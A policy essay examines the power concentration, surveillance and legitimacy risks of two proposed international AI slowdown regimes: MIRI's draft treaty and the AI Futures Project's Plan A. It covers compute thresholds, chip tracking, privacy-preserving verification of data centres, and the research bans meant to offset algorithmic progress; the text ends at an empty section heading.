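# Power concentration and legitimacy risks of a global AI slowdown

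## What a slowdown regime would control and who would run it

A slowdown regime is an international arrangement that caps or slows the development of advanced AI and enforces the limit on all countries. None exists, but several groups have published designs, and two are detailed enough to show who would hold which power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about AI, published a draft treaty called the MIRI agreement in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, in July 2026. Both concern superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The MIRI agreement would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, and Plan A would delay it to about 2040 while AI spreads widely.

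### Why some researchers want a global limit

Developers make AI with an automated process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a situation unlike its training. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that contains the MIRI agreement, that a superintelligence made this way could permanently disempower humanity. They add that even a 10% chance of extinction would far exceed the risks that governments tolerate elsewhere, such as those from nuclear power.

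Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, listed his worries about AI in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He put loss of control over AI first, then concentration of power, war between great powers, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse by terrorists or criminals. So the advocates offer a slowdown partly as a remedy for concentrated power, while their critics expect a slowdown to concentrate power.

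A limit in one country would do little on its own, because developers elsewhere would continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a limit on anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Kokotajlo sees more value in a national limit, as a first step toward an international deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow along with it.

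### Why chips make enforcement conceivable

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training creates or changes an AI model, and inference runs a finished model, for example to answer a question. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement.

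A treaty could control chips more easily than software, which is easy to copy and hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, notes that inspectors can measure compute and that only a small number of companies have much of it. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Big sites are also easy to spot. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander describes data centres as large as small cities, each drawing the output of a whole power plant. Governments can therefore count chips and inspect sites, which gives them a basis for verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The common unit for counting is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

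A weakness in the method shapes both plans. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years and about 10^22 in a little over four. A government would have to keep lowering its compute cap until it reached ordinary computers, or slow the research that reduces the compute needed.

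### The MIRI agreement

The treaty bars signatories from conducting or permitting any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report its code, data and expected compute, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Monitors can then pause the run if its results alarm them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The treaty also bans post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP.

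These thresholds are well below the compute used to train current models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have forbidden both. Existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues say they chose low thresholds because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be fatal. They leave room for negotiators to change the figures.

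Owners would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, the kind of cluster a well-funded university laboratory has, cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If half of that capacity does useful work, sixteen chips need roughly two weeks for 10^22 FLOP, five months for 10^23 and four years for 10^24. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule in about two weeks, but would need years to complete a run large enough to be banned outright.

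Compute limits become less effective as methods improve, so the treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, make it much cheaper to train, or undermine verification. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars stay legal.

An Executive Council governs all this. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides by unanimous consensus, so each has a veto. The Council sets policy and budgets, approves inspections at short notice, and appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work of tracking chips, watching training runs, testing models and updating the thresholds. In an emergency, the Director-General can change key thresholds for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. Other countries that sign can ask for inspections and send staff to the division that oversees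 research, but they do not vote on amendments, which need only the consensus of the Council. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to admit more members with power over AI, but they warn that each addition makes the agreement slower to adapt.

The halt has no end date. Its designers suggest conditions for lifting it, including a research field with a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year, the Council and the Technical Body may take steps to ensure that the state leaves without the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

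### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A explicitly as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while AI keeps improving. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors as envisioning "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely" under a deal between all the major powers.

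Kokotajlo summarizes the plan in four principles. The governments first gain time by banning what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the development of the next. Progress continues at roughly its historical pace until the mid-2030s, then stops at systems about as good as the top human experts in nearly every profession. Developers put large numbers of these systems to work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

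Total research transparency, the second principle, depends on separating the data centres that train models from those that serve customers. Companies publish logs from the training centres, covering model design, training methods and alignment techniques, while activity in the other centres stays private. The finished models also remain unpublished, since anyone with a copy could strip out its safeguards. Kokotajlo values this openness as a check on power, because a company or a president would find it harder to build hidden loyalties into AI systems if outsiders could see every step of the training.

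The third aim is wide diffusion, with several companies in several countries reaching a similar level so that nobody has a monopoly on the best AI. Kokotajlo expects this to follow largely from the first two principles, because others will catch up if the leaders cannot pull far ahead and have to publish their methods.

The last element is reversibility. The world's stock of compute would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. The parties therefore arrange to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

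According to Kokotajlo, there would be no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all members of the Consortium, the plan's name for the participating states, could check on one another. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, treats openness as the main way to decide the rules. Governments would see one another's research and object to what worries them, and they might agree to ban it.

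Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text but writes here in his own name, describes a more centralised arrangement. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would still train the models, under a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time and rate. Other countries would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

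The two descriptions are compatible only if national regulation operates within a limit set by two governments. A French or Indian regulator could supervise its country's companies but could not raise that limit. Plan A also reaches further into the economy than the MIRI agreement. In its scenario, governments use tradable limits on compute to hold economic growth to one doubling a year, and Alexander describes them confining AI-dependent growth to monitored special zones.

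| Power | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Executive Council; the Technical Body adjusts thresholds, subject to veto | United States and China raise a shared ceiling together |
| Approving training runs | Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Each government, for its own companies, below the ceiling |
| Inspecting data centres | Technical Body; the United States and China also make their own checks | Auditors from the other side; anyone can read the logs of training sites |
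| Controlling chip supply | Technical Body tracks and approves transfers | United States and China license buyers and audit factories |
| Restricting research | Technical Body maintains the list of controlled and banned topics | Governments see all frontier research and can agree to ban a practice |
| Punishing breaches | Council can demand restrictions; signatories can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres |

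The plans differ most on how long such a deal could last. Alexander gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Treaties lapse, and the START agreements on nuclear arms lasted only a few decades, with the last expiring in 2026. A government that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might build something dangerous with them after somewhat more than ten years. And as training got cheaper, a university's hardware would eventually be enough to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could fail in such ways, but they doubt that a pause of, say, five years would be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which leaders could later shorten, and they rely on research limits to keep training from getting cheaper. The underlying disagreement is over whether alignment or diplomacy is the harder problem, and neither side has strong evidence about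 how either would go over twenty years.

The AI Futures Project sets Plan A beside four other courses that an American president might take:

- Plan B: regulate American AI a little, and sabotage Chinese AI to preserve the lead.
- Plan C: spend the American lead on modest safety rules that cost no more than a few months.
- Plan D: do nothing special, and let the companies race.
- Plan S: shut down frontier AI development altogether, while existing models stay in use.

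The MIRI agreement is a detailed version of something close to Plan S. In the AI Futures Project's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. The group estimates a 5 to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

### Where politics stands in late 2026

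The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but these fall far short of negotiating a cap. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had specified which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

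The official names can mislead. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts together, and the Chinese one uses just "AI".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one substantive point, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).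 In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

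MIRI has sketched a path to its treaty in stages. The early stages include a secure channel between officials and advance notice of major training runs, and the September agreement provides a version of the channel. The later stages include limits on training and joint tests of verification, and neither government has announced talks on these.

Critics of a slowdown regime have three main objections. Enforcement would need pervasive surveillance of computing. The regime would give a few states, or one body, great authority over everyone else, with doubtful legitimacy (the right to rule). And a cap would preserve the advantages that some countries and companies hold today.

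## Surveillance of chips, data centres and AI use

The surveillance objection covers several kinds of monitoring, which affect different people. Counting the chips in a building gives inspectors information about the company that owns them, while reading the traffic between an AI model and its users does so for everyone who uses the model. Any slowdown regime must count chips, but how much it must monitor use depends on what it allows people to build and run.

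### Finding chips and following new ones

Surveillance would start with existing chips, which Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to find by combining mandatory reports, supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. They think a voluntary register would not be enough, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. They also think it would not be enough to monitor new production and wait for the old stock to become a tiny share of the total, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

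In Plan A, as summarised in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1% of sales. Analysts later find half of those chips by identifying data centres in satellite images, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who declares the rest. These figures imply a world stock of 280 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining half a percent would be about 1.4 million, enough to give governments a strong reason to keep searching.

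The authorities learn from the declarations who owns which chips and where they are. That is valuable commercial information, but it reveals nothing about the people who use the chips. The search for undeclared chips affects more people, because electricity records also cover buildings with no AI chips and some inspections on suspicion will fall on people who have nothing to declare.

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), by Scott Alexander, says that Plan A would require these factories and the companies that buy from them to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell. Alexander points out that the United States imposed similar duties in January 2026, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify their customers'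 identities, make sure that those customers verify theirs, and certify the physical security of the sites. A slowdown regime would extend this kind of paperwork to the whole chip trade.

Governments also need to know that chips stay where their owners registered them. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Alternatively, chips could transmit evidence of their own location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan to check the location of chips at cloud companies outside the United States, but Nvidia has given no start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is often enough to detect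 smuggling into another country, but not to distinguish a registered data centre from a warehouse across town, so inspectors would still have to visit.

### What the 16-chip limit means

The MIRI agreement can leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored because a dangerous training run on a cluster that small would take so long. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (40% of its capacity, rather than the half assumed earlier), the cluster would take about 18 days to reach the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP.

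A university laboratory with 24 H100s, which would have cost about $750,000 in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility. The researchers could go on using them, and short training runs would need no approval. But the 24 chips together reach 10^22 FLOP in 12 days, so the laboratory would have to report any longer run, including its data, and wait for inspectors to approve it. If the laboratory trained a model on medical scans, the report could include information about patients who had never used an AI system.

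The rule would not apply to people who own a phone, a laptop, a gaming computer or a handful of AI chips. A start-up that rents chips from a cloud company would not have to move them, because they already sit in a large data centre, but inspectors would see its larger training runs. Chatbot subscribers would notice no change at this stage.

These boundaries depend on limits on research. If the computing power needed for training kept falling threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

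Plan A's first-year threshold of 2,800 H100-equivalents is 175 times MIRI's. The higher threshold would exempt small laboratories only temporarily if, as Alexander describes, every AI chip eventually moves into a licensed data centre.

### Telling training from inference

Under both plans, the inspector must establish whether a data centre is running existing models or training new ones, which the location of its chips does not show. Some methods of doing this need no information about users.

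One option is to restrict the connections between racks of chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange huge sets of numbers so that they all work on the same version. A chatbot mostly takes in and sends out text, which is far less data. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion internal numbers, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training exchanges such updates many times an hour. An inspector could check the cables and switches without seeing any conversations. Researchers have not established how much this would slow the largest training runs.

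*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether a monitor can check an owner's account of what its chips are doing against the electric current they draw. The monitor needs a reference for the declared work, and the paper tests what happens when that reference is incomplete or corrupt. A monitor with these readings would learn how busy a data centre was, and possibly what kind of work it was doing, but not what its customers had written.

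In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who both also wrote parts of Plan A, propose that AI companies log all their computing. In their example, each entry records the type of work, the model, the chip-hours used and the user. Outside customers are identified by an account or access key. The public would see only totals, such as the share of compute used to make AI more capable, but an auditor with the full log would see how much each account had used each model. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit its loopholes. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error at about 6%.

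The data entering and leaving a cluster is the most complete evidence of how its owner used the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to record this raw evidence. The paper does not address which uses to allow. Recording the traffic is the step that matters most to users, because it captures their questions and the model's answers.

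Whether a regime needs to look at such content depends on how capable AI has become. Scher and colleagues designed the MIRI agreement to control training. They warn that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures. This is an argument for stopping early, and it explains much of the difference between the two plans. The MIRI agreement would freeze AI at a level that Scher and colleagues consider safe to use, while Plan A lets AI improve until it matches top human experts and so must also address how people use it.

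### The uranium comparison

Advocates of chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium, which governments have tracked for decades without watching ordinary people. The writer dsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, rejects the comparison in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Large quantities of non-depleted uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can stop tracking the material at the power station because they don't need to know what people do with the electricity.

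An AI chip, by contrast, is itself a general-purpose technology. It can translate a letter or help to train a dangerous model, and a government that wants to prevent only the second has to find out which is happening. The essay concludes that controls as strict as some advocates propose would intrude on the privacy and freedom of everyone who depends on the chips. dsj spent months looking for a technical way to pick out only the excessively risky uses while protecting nearly everyone else's privacy, and came to believe that there probably isn't one. The essay still supports some export controls and identity checks on buyers, but objects more strongly to stricter controls.

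The argument works better against rules on use than against rules on training. If only very large training runs are forbidden, inspectors can count chips, measure power and restrict connections. They can ignore what people use AI for, much as nuclear inspectors ignore how people use electricity. The MIRI agreement comes close to this approach, at least while existing models remain safe to run. The comparison with uranium fails once a rule depends on the user's purpose, because a chip's power consumption does not show whether a biology question is about vaccines or weapons.

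Alexander prefers a comparison with controlled drugs such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register, secure their stock and submit to inspections, and most people do not feel that this makes their society a dystopia. He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of annoyance among American industries, and otherwise to have little effect on freedom. That seems a reasonable guess for factories and data centres. But he also mentions that pharmacies record each sale to a customer in a database open to every doctor in the state. Drug control therefore also tracks users, and the equivalent for AI would be a record of each user's requests.

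In MIRI's own, more cautious reply, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse centralised AI infrastructure and the monitoring of training runs, but they think the default path is worse. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They also cite precedents, including nuclear inspections and the extensive surveillance that the US government already conducts, some of it on Americans. Nuclear inspections support their case for inspecting sites. US surveillance shows that governments can collect information on a large scale, which critics do not doubt, but it gives little assurance that safeguards would hold.

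### How private would AI use be under Plan A?

Plan A opens research to the public and keeps most use of AI hidden from the public, though not always from inspectors. The plan sorts inference by risk. People who use AI to build robots or chip factories, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics, must accept logs of what the AI does. Most chatbots and office work count as lower risk. For these, a provider may offer zero data retention (ZDR), which means it keeps no record of what users send, but only with models behind the frontier. Guards would carry the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk logs not covered by ZDR, to research data centres, where safety researchers could study them.

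The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that this leaves very little privacy. Nearly all inference would run in data centres where governments could reach the traffic through optical taps, which copy the light signal in a fibre-optic cable. The critique says the traffic would be available as readable plaintext. It also reports separate caps on inference compute for guaranteed zero data retention (ZDR), "probabilistic ZDR" and no ZDR. The term "probabilistic ZDR" suggests that inspectors could see a random fraction of the exchanges.

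| Tier | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of all three caps | People per H100-equivalent (8 billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed ZDR | 100,000 | about one millionth | 80,000 |
| Probabilistic ZDR | 100 million | about one thousandth | 80 |
| No ZDR | 100 billion | 99.9% | 0.08 |

The numbers come from the critic. One of Plan A's authors replied to the critique point by point without disputing them, and they are consistent with the plan's principle that only weaker models may run with true ZDR. But the shares depend on how much compute exists. Hamamoto reports that the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, when a fixed cap of 100 million would cover about 0.17% of them. The same cap would cover more than a third of the 280 million in the deal's first year.

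A small share of compute can also support a large share of conversations, so the caps need not expose most casual conversations with a chatbot. A model that uses 100 billion of its internal numbers for each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces, needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips could produce about 17 trillion tokens a day, or some 2,000 for every person on Earth. Real services get less out of their chips, but even a fraction of this would allow many people a short private exchange each day. The middle tier has a thousand times as much compute, which is enough for as much conversation as anyone could want.

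The critic is more worried about everything else people will use AI for. Someone who runs a business, designs a product or plans an election campaign in the 2030s would use AI, probably the best model available. According to Hamamoto, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035 in Plan A's scenario, measured by economic value. Most of that work would have to be done without ZDR. Users would also lose an alternative they have today, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Plan A would leave existing ones alone but ban the training of new ones, so the private option would fall further behind.

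In a reply below the critique, Plan A's author wrote that the plan would still work acceptably with a much larger share of ZDR and without the ban on open-weight models. The author argued that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how developers train and regulate it. The author wrote that only Plan S could seriously claim to be less frightening in this respect.

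The first point is a substantial concession, but it leaves the purpose of the low caps on ZDR unclear. Logs help investigators detect misuse and hidden training, and ZDR removes some of that evidence. If Plan A works nearly as well without that evidence, the caps sacrifice privacy for little benefit. If it does not, allowing more ZDR makes the plan less safe, and the author would need to say by how much.

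The second point is about how likely governments are to abuse their access. More companies, more countries and open research might make it harder for a government to build a secret system for spying on AI users, but they don't reduce what the taps can collect. A government under Plan D could also order companies to hand over their users' data, and very capable AI would help it analyse them, but it would have to create the access that Plan A builds into every large data centre from the start. The reply therefore gives a reason to prefer Plan A overall, but does not show that Plan A would expose users less. Its remark about Plan S is more persuasive. A regime that stops frontier training altogether can rely mainly on declarations and physical inspections.

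Users' privacy is already limited. Alexander recalls that OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT account of the person who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Months before the attack, about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities to the user's posts about gun violence, and the company decided not to. Alexander argues that only something like Plan A, with its ZDR for consumers, would end this kind of monitoring. That claim is too strong if the critic is right about the caps, because ZDR would then cover only weaker models and a small part of total use, and automatic filters would still screen that use for misuse.

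### Checking traffic without reading it

It is possible to copy traffic without reading it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Network taps copy the traffic, and small, highly secure devices compute a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its content. The inspector later picks some records at random. A computer with no outside connection repeats the recorded computations with the model that the operator has declared and compares the results with the recorded ones. The results would differ if the chips had really been training a new model.

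With random sampling, the system has to open very few records to catch an operator who falsifies many. If it checks one in 1,000, an operator with 1,000 false records has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of escaping detection. With 5,000 false records, the chance falls below 1%, and a large training run would produce far more than 5,000. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day would have one checked about every 50 days.

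Whether a person could read that message depends on who controls the computer that repeats the work. If the inspecting government controls it, users and companies have to trust that no secrets leak. If the operator controls it, the secrets are safer, but the inspector knows less about what the program does. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs, could remove this dilemma. They still require far more computing than the original work, and the MIRI paper treats them as an option for when they mature.

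The same paper describes its system as a versatile platform. Besides distinguishing training from inference, the system could check that a data centre runs only approved models and that nobody uses them for forbidden purposes. This versatility is useful to a regime whose needs may change, but it also means that equipment installed for a narrow check could later support a much broader one.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might cover. Verification would need purpose-built devices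 in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified and can use to process sensitive records privately. Even after five years, the researchers expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

The individual parts are at an early stage. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems with the optical hardware, including whether a signal needs amplification after a tap has split it. It is also unclear whether manufacturers could produce enough taps with sufficient capacity in time. The note recommends a first demonstration in a data centre that only runs inference. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple hope that similar technology would let a developer prove that its model had passed a safety test without exposing the model, but engineers have not yet developed that technology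 either.

A government that wanted to halt training today would have to use cruder methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models running from the start, with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. The first approach protects privacy but deprives people of AI services they rely on, while the second keeps those services running but requires trusting the inspectors.

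The Oxford findings and dsj's view that no suitable mechanism exists seem to conflict partly because they concern different tasks. A well-designed system could confirm which model ran, and how much computing it used, without showing anyone the content. Judging a user's intentions is harder. Software can flag a suspicious chemistry question, but someone has to decide which questions count as suspicious, and probably has to look at the doubtful cases. Privacy-preserving verification therefore answers the surveillance objection well where a treaty limits only training, but only partly where it also limits use.

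Rivalry between the US and China might protect users to some extent. Each government would want to keep the other's equipment from reading the traffic of its companies and agencies, so each has a reason to insist on methods that reveal as little as possible. They do not have the same reason to protect citizens from their own officials. A tap that revealed nothing to China about an American's conversations could still pass them to an American agency, if American law allowed it.

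## Limits on research and the monitoring of researchers

A fixed cap on compute weakens as algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Governments can respond by monitoring smaller and smaller computers, or by restricting the research behind that progress. The MIRI agreement restricts research, while Plan A would publish nearly all research and regulate how companies use it in their data centres.

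### How fast a compute cap erodes

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold, after about 4.2 years. A job that needs 16 chips would fit on one after about 2.5 years.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Some newer work supports it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three separate sources that estimate the compute needed halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a three- to fourfold fall each year.

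Other recent estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach a given score on an index of ten tests. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the method is noisy. Taking other studies into account, its best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says his answer might change from day to day.

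At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year. The paper is mainly about the compute needed to run models, but three of the four estimates are for training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 16 chips to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |
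| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| MIRI, newer estimate | 20-fold | 1.5 years | 11 months |

The higher estimates are more relevant to a treaty because they include catching up with the help of existing models. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, which is called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its predecessor's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The MIRI agreement leaves existing models in use, so developers could still distill them during a halt, at least in runs too small to report. Part of the measured fall is probably illusory, since newer models may be tuned to the tests or generate longer reasoning before they answer. A critic who raised these points in the comments on MIRI's estimate still thought threefold was too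 low.

AI is also starting to speed up the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. If AI doubled the pace of research, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability would become ninefold. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 FLOP after 2.1 years, and the 16-chip job would fit on one chip after 1.3 years. Tadepalli simulated whether such research could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff, and found that it did in 49% of runs. He concludes that this outcome is plausible, but warns against reading the 49% as a probability. His model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a treaty would restrict.

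A cap might slow progress because some improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that ten years of better methods may have produced only a 20-fold gain for runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. Most of the improvement came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But the treaty's thresholds are at least a million times higher than 10^16 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, the same research implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.2-fold a year, although Ho points out that this figure extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

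Even the slow rate would eventually undermine a long halt. A 20-fold gain over ten years is about 1.35-fold a year, so a 16-chip job would fit on one chip after nine years. Lowering the cap occasionally could offset this during a pause of a few years. A halt of several decades, which Scher and colleagues want to be able to sustain, would require almost stopping progress.

### The research ban in the MIRI agreement

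Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect that, if methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold improvement per year, and a different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips. Regulators could gradually lower a cap on compute if methods improved steadily, but a jump might leave them no time to respond. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research, though they acknowledge that this is controversial and normally a bad idea.

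The ban covers four areas:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for spreading training across many sites outside monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, sorts the work in these areas into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Governments must stop prohibited research in their own countries and must not assist it elsewhere. The treaty defines assistance to include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The Director-General's 30-day emergency powers also cover the boundaries of restricted research.

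Suppose a doctoral student found a way to train language models with a tenth of the usual compute. The student could not publish the method, and a professor who heard about it could not teach it. A national agency would run a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries and pass the reports to the Research Controls division.

Narrow applications are exempt only if the work does not advance general capabilities, which can be hard to predict. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 as a better method for tasks such as machine translation, and it became the basis of nearly all general-purpose language models. A regulator who treated that paper as applied research would have missed a major advance in general capabilities. To be sure of catching the next one, a regulator would have to examine a great deal of ordinary computer science.

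Data centre inspections provide a second check on the ban. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors who find an unfamiliar technique in the code have evidence that someone has done forbidden research. Inspecting code is much less intrusive than questioning people, but it does not cover runs too small to report, which are the ones that better algorithms make dangerous.

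### Who would be watched

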